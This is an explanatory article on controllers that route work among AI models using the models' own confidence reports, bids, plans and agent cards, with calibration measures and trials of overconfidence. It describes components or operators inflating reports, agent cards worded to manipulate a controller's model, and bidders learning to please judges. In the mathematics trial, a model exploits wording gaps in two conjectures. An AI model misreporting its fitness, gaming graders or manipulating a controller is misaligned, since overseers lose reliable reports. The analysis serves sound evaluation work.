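# Controllers that select among AI components using the components' own self-assessments

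## How a controller uses its components' self-assessments

Many AI systems contain several models. A company may use a cheap model for simple requests and an expensive one for hard requests, or combine a model that writes code with others that search documents or read images. The controller is the program or model that decides which of them gets each task. Engineers also call it a supervisor, an orchestrator or a router. Its components are the models, agents and learned modules it can choose from.

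Some controllers choose among components by collecting a self-report from each one. A self-report is anything the component supplies about its own fitness for the task, such as a probability of success, an estimate of value, a bid, or a description of its skills.

A controller might need to get a bug fixed in a Python library and have three language models to choose from. It sends each model a description of the bug and asks for its chance of success before any work begins. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), a test of how well AI agents forecast their own performance, asked models to "Estimate the probability that you could complete this task correctly in one attempt" and gave them the full problem statement and the commands that would check the solution. If the three models return 85%, 70% and 60%, the controller gives the bug to the first model, runs the library's tests on the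 result and records whether the fix passed.

Choosing the highest report is the simplest rule, and it ignores price. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, describe a controller that splits a question into steps and holds an auction for each step. Every candidate model states its confidence, the controller corrects that figure using past results, and the step goes to the model with the highest score:

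score = p^γ − β × C

Here p is the corrected confidence and C is a cost between 0 and 1 that combines price and speed. The exponent γ, at most 1, shrinks the differences between very high confidences, and β sets how much cost matters. Suppose γ = 1, model A has p = 0.9 and C = 0.8, and model B has p = 0.7 and C = 0.2. At β = 0.001, the default in *Agora*, cost only breaks ties and A wins easily. At β = 0.5, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6, so B gets the step. The auction also adds queries, since the controller must ask every eligible model about every step. With five steps and four models, that makes twenty extra queries.

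A controller can also rely less on the reports. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the controller should keep its own estimate of whether, for example, a piece of code will pass its tests, and treat a component's stated chance as noisy evidence. It uses earlier outcomes to judge how reliable each component's figures are. A report of 85% can therefore lower the controller's estimate if that component's past reports of 85% mostly preceded failures.

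### External routers

The main alternative is an external router, which predicts from the task and past results which component will do well, without consulting the components. Many commercial products work this way. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a router that uses a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to rate how complex each request is, then weighs expected quality against the cost in tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), which covers the public beta, the classifier also scores ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model from Anthropic, but its success rate was ten points lower. InfoQ also reports that practitioners have questioned how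 the stakes rating holds up over a long agent session.

Other vendors sell similar designs. *Introducing Auto Routing on the TrueFoundry AI Gateway* (Jain, 2026) describes a router that sorts requests into three tiers of complexity and picks a model assigned to the tier. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* also uses tiers, and moves a request up one tier when it gets stuck in a loop of retries. This last feature uses the component's observed behaviour as a signal, not a self-report.

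Research systems describe the task in more detail. *SeLMRoute* (2026) asks a separate model a fixed set of questions about sixteen properties of the request, such as the type of reasoning and the knowledge it requires, and how exact the answer must be. It keeps the answers as probabilities because rounding each one to its most likely value would lose information. A second learned model then estimates how well each candidate would perform on a request with those properties.

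An external router can use one small classifier instead of querying every component, and components cannot get tasks by overstating their chances of success. However, the router needs past results, and it has few or none for a newly added component.

### What a component may be able to add

The argument for asking components to assess themselves is that they may have information about their fit for a task that the controller lacks. Fradkin and Krishnan make this argument with a small economic model of two agents, one stronger and more expensive, the other weaker and cheaper. Which tasks each agent can solve depends partly on chance, and the controller has only the averages.

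Suppose a solved task is worth $10. The strong agent costs $3 per task and solves 80% of tasks, the weak agent costs $1 and solves 50%, and their successes are independent. Always using the strong agent yields an average of 0.8 × $10 − $3 = $5 per task, while always using the weak one yields $4. Running both on every task solves 90% of tasks but costs $4 per task, so it also yields $5.

If each agent instead reports without error whether it will succeed, the controller uses the weak agent on the 50% of tasks it can solve and the strong agent on the 40% that only the strong one can solve. It spends nothing on the remaining 10%. The average yield rises to 0.5 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = $7.30, and the agents still solve the same 90% of tasks.

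Fradkin and Krishnan offer the model as an intuition pump, and no real component forecasts without error. Their practical condition is much weaker and requires only that a report contain information about the task that the controller lacks. Asking adds little if the report only restates what the controller could have worked out alone.

Researchers disagree about whether language models meet even that condition. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports an experiment with two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, each fine-tuned to predict both its own correctness and the other's on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. That might have been because Qwen could answer more of the questions, so in another version of the experiment the models predicted whether an answer would be correct without seeing the response. This version also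 gave little sign that a model has private information about its own correctness.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) points to a weakness in comparisons of this kind. Models often fail on the same questions, so an outside model can predict another model's success from its own, and the comparison will not reveal any private signal the other model has. A controller's choice matters mainly on tasks where some components would succeed and others would fail, and these are the tasks where an outside model's own success is least useful for prediction.

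*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, offers some indirect evidence in favour of self-reports. It tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps to predict the model's behaviour, then swapped in explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in every family tested. This evidence is indirect because predicting how a model behaves is a different problem from predicting whether it will fix a bug.

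The case for asking components to assess themselves looks stronger when different parties run them. Fradkin and Krishnan note that an agent combines a model, an execution environment, supporting software and whatever state its operator provides. A component with access to a private database may be able to answer a question that its underlying model could not answer alone, and the controller could not infer this from the wording of the question.

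### The Contract Net Protocol

Controllers were asking components to assess themselves long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes such a controller for networks of computers that divide up a problem. A node with a task to hand out acts as the task's manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Other nodes check whether they are eligible and rank the announcements they have received. When a node becomes idle, it can bid on the task that suits it best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. Roles are temporary, and a node that wins a task can split it up and manage the parts.

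Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 announces a task for nodes that have sensors and lie in its area. Node 42 bids with its position and a list of three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract that names two of them.

A node assesses itself twice in this exchange, first when it judges which tasks suit it and again when it describes its capabilities. By design, the bid contains no probability of success, so the manager has to infer from the description how well the node suits the task. Smith discusses an earlier system in which a bid was a single number, the amount of spare memory on the machine, and objects that memory is only one of the dimensions on which a node can suit a task. A controller that asks language models for a probability returns to single-number bids. These are easy to rank if a reported 80% reflects the same chance of success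 for every bidder.

Smith also assumed that the nodes cooperate. The protocol does not check that node 42 has the sensors it lists. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025), a more recent proposal for AI agents, identifies the lack of a way to verify capabilities as one limitation of Smith's design.

### Ignorance and misrepresentation

A component's self-report can be wrong because the component has no good estimate of how likely it is to succeed. This is common in language models. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most predicted their own successes better than chance.

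Self-assessments can also fail through misrepresentation, when the component or its operator has a better estimate than the one it reports. An operator who earns a fee for every task has a reason to add fifteen points to each report. Training can inflate reports unintentionally if it rewards a component for winning tasks but never penalises it for failing them. Reports can also be too low, for instance when a component bears the cost of hard tasks and gains nothing from them.

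When a component claims an 85% chance of solving a task but solves only half of such tasks, a controller cannot tell from that one report whether the component is overconfident or its operator inflated the figure. If the error is stable, the controller can learn its size from past results and subtract it. This correction may not work against deliberate inflation, because an operator who notices it can raise the next report to compensate.

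### Calibration and discrimination

To judge self-reports, a controller needs a record of past reports and their outcomes, which it can check for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, a well-calibrated component solves 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Discrimination is how well the reports separate the tasks the component will solve from those it won't, regardless of the reports' average level.

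A component can be calibrated without discriminating between the tasks it will solve and those it will fail, and vice versa. Suppose components A and B each attempt ten tasks and solve seven. A reports 70% confidence on every task, so it is calibrated, but the controller cannot use its reports to decide which tasks to give it. B reports 90% on the seven tasks it solves and 80% on the three it fails. It discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because it fails every task it rates at 80%.

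Three measures are standard:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the reports by level, takes the gap between the average report and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For B this is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31.
- AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher report than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. B's seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs, and the success has the higher report in all of them. For A, all 21 pairs are ties.
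- The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better.

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Reports | 70% on every task | 90% on solved tasks, 80% on failed ones |
| Average report minus success rate | 0 points | 17 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
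| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The Brier scores are almost equal, although the components have opposite faults. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it can rank two components without showing what is wrong with either. ECE's weakness is that it depends on how the reports are grouped. Combining B's reports of 80% and 90% into one group lowers B's ECE from 0.31 to 0.17.

B's fault is also easier to fix. A controller with enough of B's record can treat a report of 90% as near-certain success and 80% as near-certain failure. Reinterpreting A's reports doesn't help, because they are always the same.

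### Why a comparison needs both

If a controller chooses between A and B by taking the higher report, B gets every task, including the 30% it fails, because B never reports less than 80% and A never reports more than 70%. The system then solves 70% of its tasks, no more than either component would alone. B's reports perfectly separate the tasks it solves from those it fails, which it rates at 80%, but the controller doesn't benefit from this because B is poorly calibrated. If the controller instead sent A every task that B rates at 80%, and A's successes were independent of B's, the system would solve 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 91% of its tasks.

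Calibration without discrimination is little more useful. If A's only alternative is a component that reports 60% for every task and solves 60% of them, the controller always picks A. It could have made the same choice from a table of average scores, without any self-assessments. Reports can improve on such a table only if they vary with the task and a given level means the same thing across components.

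AUROC doesn't show whether components' reports differ in level, because it depends only on the order of one component's reports. Halving all of them leaves it unchanged. A controller that consults a single component can set its cut-off to match, but the omission is a serious problem for one that ranks several components against each other, because language models differ widely in how much they overstate their chances of success. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, models estimated their chances before starting work. On one of its two benchmarks, the average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. If Qwen3.5-9B reports 80% on a task and GLM-5.2 reports 60%, a controller that compares the raw figures chooses Qwen3.5-9B. Subtracting each model's average excess, a crude correction, gives 42% for Qwen3.5-9B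 and 47% for GLM-5.2, so the controller would choose GLM-5.2 instead.

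## Choosing which self-report to ask for

In most of the examples so far, the self-report was a probability that a model stated in words. A controller can instead read the probabilities a model assigned to the words in its answer, check whether the model repeats that answer when asked again, use a model trained to signal doubt, ask for a plan, or rely on a description that the component's operator published in advance. These reports differ in the computation and access they require, and each leaves out something a controller might need.

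### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the token probabilities as it writes. However, the controller gets the result only after the component has written an answer, and only if the component returns the probabilities along with the text.

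The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of 5 tokens scores 0.77 and an answer of 20 tokens scores 0.36. A controller that keeps answers scoring above 0.5 would keep the short answer but not the long one, even though every token in both had the same probability.

The per-token average (the geometric mean) gives both answers 0.95, but it has its own bias, because one doubtful token lowers the average less in a longer answer. Suppose each answer contains one token at 0.2 and the rest are at 0.99. The 20-token answer then averages 0.91 and the 5-token answer 0.72, even though the doubtful token in the longer answer may be the name or date that decides whether it is right.

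Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues found both biases in *Language Model Cascades* (2024), which tested a cascade of two models from Google's old FLAN-T5 family. The product led the controller to pass too many long answers to the second model, and the average led it to pass too many short ones. The researchers then sorted each answer's token probabilities and used the value at a fixed position in the list, such as the lowest. The lowest value was good at flagging repetitive or garbled translations, but no single position worked best on every task.

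They therefore trained a small neural network on the values at several positions, plus the product and the average, to predict when the large model would be right and the small one wrong. They scored each method by the quality of the cascade's answers as the share of questions passed to the large model varied from none to all. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, the product did 13% worse than passing on questions at random, the average did 4% better and the network did 15% better. The network was the most consistent method, though the product beat it on some datasets, including one with questions in Swahili.

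Length still distorts these scores in newer systems. *Route to Remember* (2026), a study of how agents select from their memories, found that on one group of questions the average token probability was largely a proxy for answer length, with a correlation of 0.65. To hold length constant, its controller gives the model the same six-token refusal for every question and reads the probability the model assigns to it. This probability separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.94. However, that result covers only answerability, and a model can still get an answerable question wrong.

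The text before an answer also affects its score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. AUROC also rose, from 0.57 to 0.76, so the prompt changed the ranking of the answers as well as the level of the scores. A controller that compares components by token probability should at least compute each score with the prompt that produced the answer.

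Token probabilities can be good enough for simple routing. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that could answer a question themselves or pass it to a stronger model in the cloud. The average token probability had a mean AUROC of 0.68 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and 0.78 on TriviaQA. A simple external router trained on MMLU-Pro questions scored 0.66 there but only 0.55 on TriviaQA, little better than guessing. The router took under a millisecond per question, while the token probabilities took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds because the small model had to answer first.

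These results come from questions with fairly short answers. A coding agent may write thousands of tokens of commands and edits to fix one bug, and most of those tokens have little bearing on whether the fix will pass its tests.

### A probability stated in words

Any component that reads and writes text can state its chance of success, so this self-report is the easiest to collect. The controller can request the estimate with the answer or in a separate query, or it can ask before the component starts work, which changes what the estimate measures.

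The extra query averaged only about 340 tokens per problem in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026), which tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The model also predicted its own success better than other capable models did. That result is in tension with *Generalized Correctness Models*, which found little sign that models have private information about their own correctness. The stated probability was less useful for deciding what to do next, because when gpt-oss was unsure, its confidence did not show which form of collaboration between models, if any, would solve the problem.

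A more basic difficulty is that many models give nearly the same confidence figure every time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Asking in a separate query may not help. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes experiments in which stated confidence tracked correctness poorly with or without a separate query.

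The controller can get a finer-grained confidence score from the same question if it has access to token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that reads the probabilities of all ten digits at the point where the model writes its confidence. Each digit stands for the middle of a range, so 7 counts as 0.75 and 9 as 0.95. If a model gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 7 a probability of 0.4, the controller would see only a 9 in the text, but this method gives a score of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87.

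A controller can also measure a model's confidence with a yes-or-no question. Nguyen asked each model whether it was confident it could answer correctly, then divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds because the model did not have to answer first, but the mean AUROC on MMLU-Pro was 0.61, compared with 0.68 for token probabilities.

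### Agreement among repeated answers

A controller can also ask a component the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. This requires only the text of the answers, and the controller does not have to ask about confidence. Five attempts at a bug fix cost about five times as much as one. The controller needs a way to recognise equivalent answers, which is easy for multiple-choice questions but hard for code, where two very different fixes may both work.

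The larger problem is that a model can repeat a mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run, and found that agreement predicted correctness only weakly. On the science questions, gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini agreed with itself less often but was about as accurate. A controller that compared the two by agreement would therefore tend to favour the larger model without getting better answers. A smaller check on Anthropic's newer Claude models found the same overconfidence in the strongest one.

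Perfect agreement among repeated answers can even be a bad sign. In *Route to Remember*, on questions that tested the limits of what the memory contained, accuracy was 97% when 95 to 99% of the answers matched but only 40% when all of them did. The model repeated a wrong name word for word, while correct refusals varied in wording. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a model kept replying that it could not tell from its documents. Its replies agreed closely, but this did not mean it could answer the question.

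It is not clear that agreement is a better signal than a stated probability. Ding compared them on 50 of the science questions with gpt-4.1-mini. Correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement and 0.21 with stated confidence, but the sample was too small to rank the two signals, and the model gave a usable confidence figure on only 39 of the questions.

### A trained confidence signal

A controller's owner who can fine-tune a component can train it to signal when it is likely to be wrong. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this, called Self-REF. A small model first answers training questions with known solutions. The researchers then add a special token for confidence after each correct answer and another for doubt after each wrong one.

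They then fine-tune the model on these labelled answers. Ordinary training on the wrong answers would teach the model to repeat them, so on those examples they train it only to predict the doubt token. On the correct examples, they train it to predict both the answer and the confidence token.

After training, the model adds one of the two tokens to each new answer. The controller reads the probabilities of both tokens and calculates:

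score = P(confidence token) / (P(confidence token) + P(doubt token))

If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. The controller keeps answers that score above its cut-off and sends the other questions to a larger model.

Chuang and colleagues used Llama3-8B as the small model and Llama3-70B as the large one. They measured how many questions the controller had to send to the large model for the system to match the large model's accuracy. The test sets were MMLU, OpenbookQA (school science), GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and MedQA (medical exams).

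| Report used by the controller | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Yes-or-no question | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Token probability | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Token probability after fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Self-REF | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

Fine-tuning can make the small model better at answering the questions, which would also reduce the share it has to pass on. The fourth row helps separate this effect from the value of the confidence tokens, because it also uses a fine-tuned model. On MMLU, that model still had to pass on 90% of the questions, compared with 39% for Self-REF. The gap was much smaller on GSM8K. With Mistral-7B as the small model, Self-REF had to pass on 50 to 75% of questions.

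On MMLU, Self-REF led to much better routing than fine-tuned token probabilities did, although its calibration was worse, with a Brier score of 0.32 against 0.21. An owner choosing between self-reports should therefore test the routing each one produces as well as its calibration.

The signal depends on the training questions. When Chuang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on OpenbookQA and tested it on MMLU, the controller had to pass 70% of questions to the large model, compared with 39% when they trained it on MMLU itself. They tested only a choice between one small model and one large one, and left routing among several specialised models to future work, so it is unknown whether a score of 0.75 would mean the same thing for two components trained this way.

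### Plans as bids

A plan describes how a component would do the task, which lets others judge whether the approach is likely to work. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, use plans as bids in an auction called SALE:

1. Every agent reads the task and writes a short plan.
2. The controller estimates the cost of using each agent by multiplying the agent's price per token by the length of its plan and a fitted weight.
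3. All the agents, including the bidder, score each plan from 0 to 5. The controller combines these scores with the plan's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the agent was about each next token as it wrote.
4. The plan with the lowest cost minus value becomes the provisional winner.
5. Agents cheaper than the provisional winner see winning and losing plans from similar past tasks and write a revised plan. If a revised plan scores better, its author gets the task.

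Suppose the most expensive agent charges $0.36 per million tokens and writes a plan of 200 tokens, while the cheapest charges $0.05 and writes 300. Before weighting, their costs are 0.36 × 200 = 72 and 0.05 × 300 = 15, so the expensive agent needs a clearly better plan to be selected. Plan length is only a rough guide to the final cost, since its correlation with the length of the agent's full run was 0.39. Alazraki and colleagues treat higher entropy as a sign that the plan contains more information and less repetition, whereas a controller that reads token probabilities would treat the same uncertainty as a reason for doubt.

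The tests of SALE used four Qwen3 agents, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, on search and coding tasks that take people between a few seconds and an hour. On search tasks, SALE solved 67.3%, compared with 63.8% for the largest agent alone, and the average price fell from $0.36 to $0.21 per million tokens. On coding tasks, it solved 61.1%, compared with 58.4%, and the price fell to $0.27. None of the four existing routers tested solved more tasks overall than the largest agent in either domain. Writing and judging the plans added less than 1% to the total cost, because a full run uses far more tokens than a plan.

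Most of the improvement on search tasks came from the first round of bidding. Without revised plans, SALE solved 66.4% of search tasks and 59.9% of coding tasks. Agents learn to revise their plans from a memory of which plans won past auctions, not from whether those plans led to correct results. This worked in the tests, where no agent had anything to gain from winning, but an operator paid for every task could use the same record to learn what the judges like, or shorten its plans to look cheaper.

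### Standing descriptions and agent cards

Each report above concerns a single task. A component's operator can also publish a general description of its skills, which controllers can read before they have a task for it. The best-known format is the agent card of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents built by different organisations pass tasks to one another. Google released the protocol in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). An agent publishes its card as a file at a fixed address on its website.

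Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* requires the card to give the agent's name, version and description, the addresses where other programs can reach it, and the formats it accepts and returns. A field called "capabilities" covers technical features such as streaming, not how well the agent performs. The card must also list the agent's skills, each with an identifier, a name, a description and keywords. Example requests are optional. A card for a coding agent might list a skill called "Fix Python bugs", with the keywords "python" and "debugging" and a sample bug report.

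The format has no field for a success rate, a price or a level of confidence. Google Cloud calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept" but says it should cover what the agent is likely to succeed at. If the card has a digital signature, a controller can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the agent can actually fix Python bugs.

*We Have All the Cards* (2026) describes how a controller downloads the cards of possible agents, puts their text into its language model's prompt and decides whether to call them. A card's wording can therefore determine which agent gets the work. Ghumare advises developers that the example requests are "closer to product copy than to documentation". Registries may not check whether the claims are true. According to Google Cloud's *JSON schemas*, the company's registry checks whether a card follows the A2A format, then makes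 the skills searchable by keyword.

Even a card written in good faith may not help much in a close choice. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) points out that descriptions can omit relevant abilities or overlap with other agents' descriptions, and that putting every description into every prompt adds cost and delay. If three agents all claim to fix Python bugs, the controller has little basis for choosing among them. Cards can also be deceptive. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that malicious agents can claim valuable skills they lack to attract work, and an operator can also word a description to manipulate the controller's model.

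A card resembles the lists of sensors that nodes included in their bids in Smith's Contract Net, but a node generated its bid after receiving the task. An operator writes a card before the task is known, so the controller cannot use it to predict which of two bugs the agent is more likely to fix.

### Comparing the options

Which self-report to ask for depends partly on who runs the components. An owner who runs the models can read token probabilities directly or fine-tune the models, and no outside operator can alter the figures. A controller that buys work from other companies may get only text. The last column of the table assumes that an outside operator runs the component and wants more tasks.

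| Report | Access needed | Extra cost per task | Comparability between components | Ease of inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The answer and its token probabilities | Almost none once the component has answered | Poor; scores vary with length and prompt | Easy if the operator supplies the figures |
| Stated probability | Text only | One short query, or a few words added to the answer | Poor without correction; models overstate by different amounts | Very easy |
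| Agreement | Text only | Several full answers | Poor; some models repeat their mistakes more than others | Easy; the operator can return the same answer every time |
| Trained signal | Ability to fine-tune, labelled answers and token probabilities | Almost none after training | Untested across several trained components | Easy if the operator trains the model or supplies the score |
| Plan as a bid | Text; SALE also needs token probabilities | A plan from each component and a score from each judge | Better, because the same judges score every plan | Harder, but operators can learn what the judges reward |
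| Agent card | A published file | Tokens to read the card | Poor; descriptions have no common scale | Very easy |

A controller can use several of these self-reports in stages. It might use agent cards to draw up a shortlist, ask the shortlisted agents for a probability or a plan, and check token probabilities once the chosen agent has answered. Averaging different reports can make them less useful. When Nguyen averaged token probabilities with the yes-or-no score for Qwen-2.5-7B, AUROC was 0.63, down from 0.71 for token probabilities alone.

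## Measuring whether the reports can be trusted

Access and cost narrow the choice of self-report, but they don't show how far a controller can rely on it. To find that out, the owner has to run a trial on tasks with outcomes that someone can check. The same procedure works for any report that gives a probability:

1. Choose tasks that resemble the controller's real work, and label each one by type, such as bug fixes or questions about documents.
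2. Record each component's report before anyone knows the outcome.
3. Let the component do the task.
4. Grade the result with something other than the component, such as hidden tests.
5. For each component and type of task, compute the average overconfidence (average report minus success rate), ECE, Brier score and AUROC, with an interval around each.

### Recording the reports and grading the work

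The report has to refer to one clearly defined event. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that an agent may report low confidence because the task is hard or because the request is vague. Matsnev therefore has the agent give separate figures for its confidence in its next action and its doubt about whether the user has given enough detail. The difference matters to a controller because a vague request calls for a question to the user, while a hard task may call for a stronger component.

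Reasoning models can solve a short task in their reasoning before they state a forecast, which makes it harder to collect a report before the work begins. For this reason, Barkan and colleagues set the models' reasoning budget to zero when they collected forecasts on short Python tasks in 2025.

Asking for a report might also change how the component works. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) gets the probability from a separate query whose answer the working agent never uses. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) tested for this effect by comparing 25 runs in which a model reported its confidence with 25 matched runs in which it did not. They detected no difference in how many guesses the model needed.

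A faulty grader can make good reports look bad. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models on 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, then audited the program that graded the answers. Two questions proved defective when checked against their source documents, and several conclusions depended on how the program matched answers.

Components should also be tested on the same tasks. A component that gives no usable report on hard tasks will look better than one that reports on everything, unless the owner compares them only on tasks where both reported.

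### A worked example from mathematics

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., November 2026) describes a trial of this kind. The researchers asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave its probability of settling each one on 12 August and worked on them until 1 September. The proof checker Lean verified the solutions.

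The researchers excluded 13 of the conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and three did not state a clear true-or-false question. In the other two, the wording omitted a condition and the model exploited the gap, so its answers were correct for the question as written but did not settle the conjecture the mathematicians intended. A grader that checked only whether the proofs were valid would have counted 11 successes instead of 9.

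| Stated probability | Problems | Average report | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The average report was 61.7% and the model solved 9 of 87 problems, or 10.3%, so it was overconfident by 51 percentage points. The rows of the table give the ECE:

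ECE = (42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 0.51

Read as probabilities, the model's reports had a Brier score of 0.35, where lower is better. A forecaster that always reported 50% would have scored 0.25, and one that always reported the true rate, 10.3%, would have scored 0.103 × 0.897 = 0.09.

The model's ratings still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A controller with the budget for only a few attempts would have done well to try the highest-rated problems first.

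The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, so the overconfidence is clear. The AUROC is less certain because it depends on only nine successes. The choice of problems probably also added to the overconfidence, because the model listed conjectures it rated as ones it could settle, and a list chosen that way tends to include ones it overrated.

### Coding agents before and after the work

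In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues ran a similar trial on software tasks for *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which a typical solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files.

A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the code but not run anything. Before the work, it saw the task description and the code. During the work, it saw the record of the attempt so far, and afterwards the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In another version of this final review, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

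| Model and share of tasks solved | When it reported | Average report | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
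| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Estimates of success reported after the work averaged 73%, 77% and 61%, against true success rates of 35%, 22% and 27%. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

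A controller that ignored the reports and assigned each model its average success rate would have had Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, all better than the scores in the table.

Discrimination was weak too. The AUROC was higher before the work than after it for all three models, even though the reviewer had more information once the patch existed. The sample is too small to establish the difference. GPT's 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and halving the width of such an interval takes about four times as many tasks. A trial of 100 tasks can therefore reveal gross overconfidence but may not show which component discriminates best.

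Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting it would need. After reading the finished patch, the reviewer called the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

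The results are particularly discouraging for a controller that has to choose among the three models. If any estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of tasks before starting work, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When nearly all components predict success, a controller can learn little from their reports about which one should get the task.

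### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

The instruction to look for bugs lowered the estimates for all three models and gave each its lowest expected calibration error (ECE). It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task, because the agent took more steps.

In one case the closer review was clearly more accurate. A patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, added a missing identifier to a list of fields, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer found the change consistent with the surrounding code and gave it 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later function would still drop the identifier from the output, and gave it 25%.

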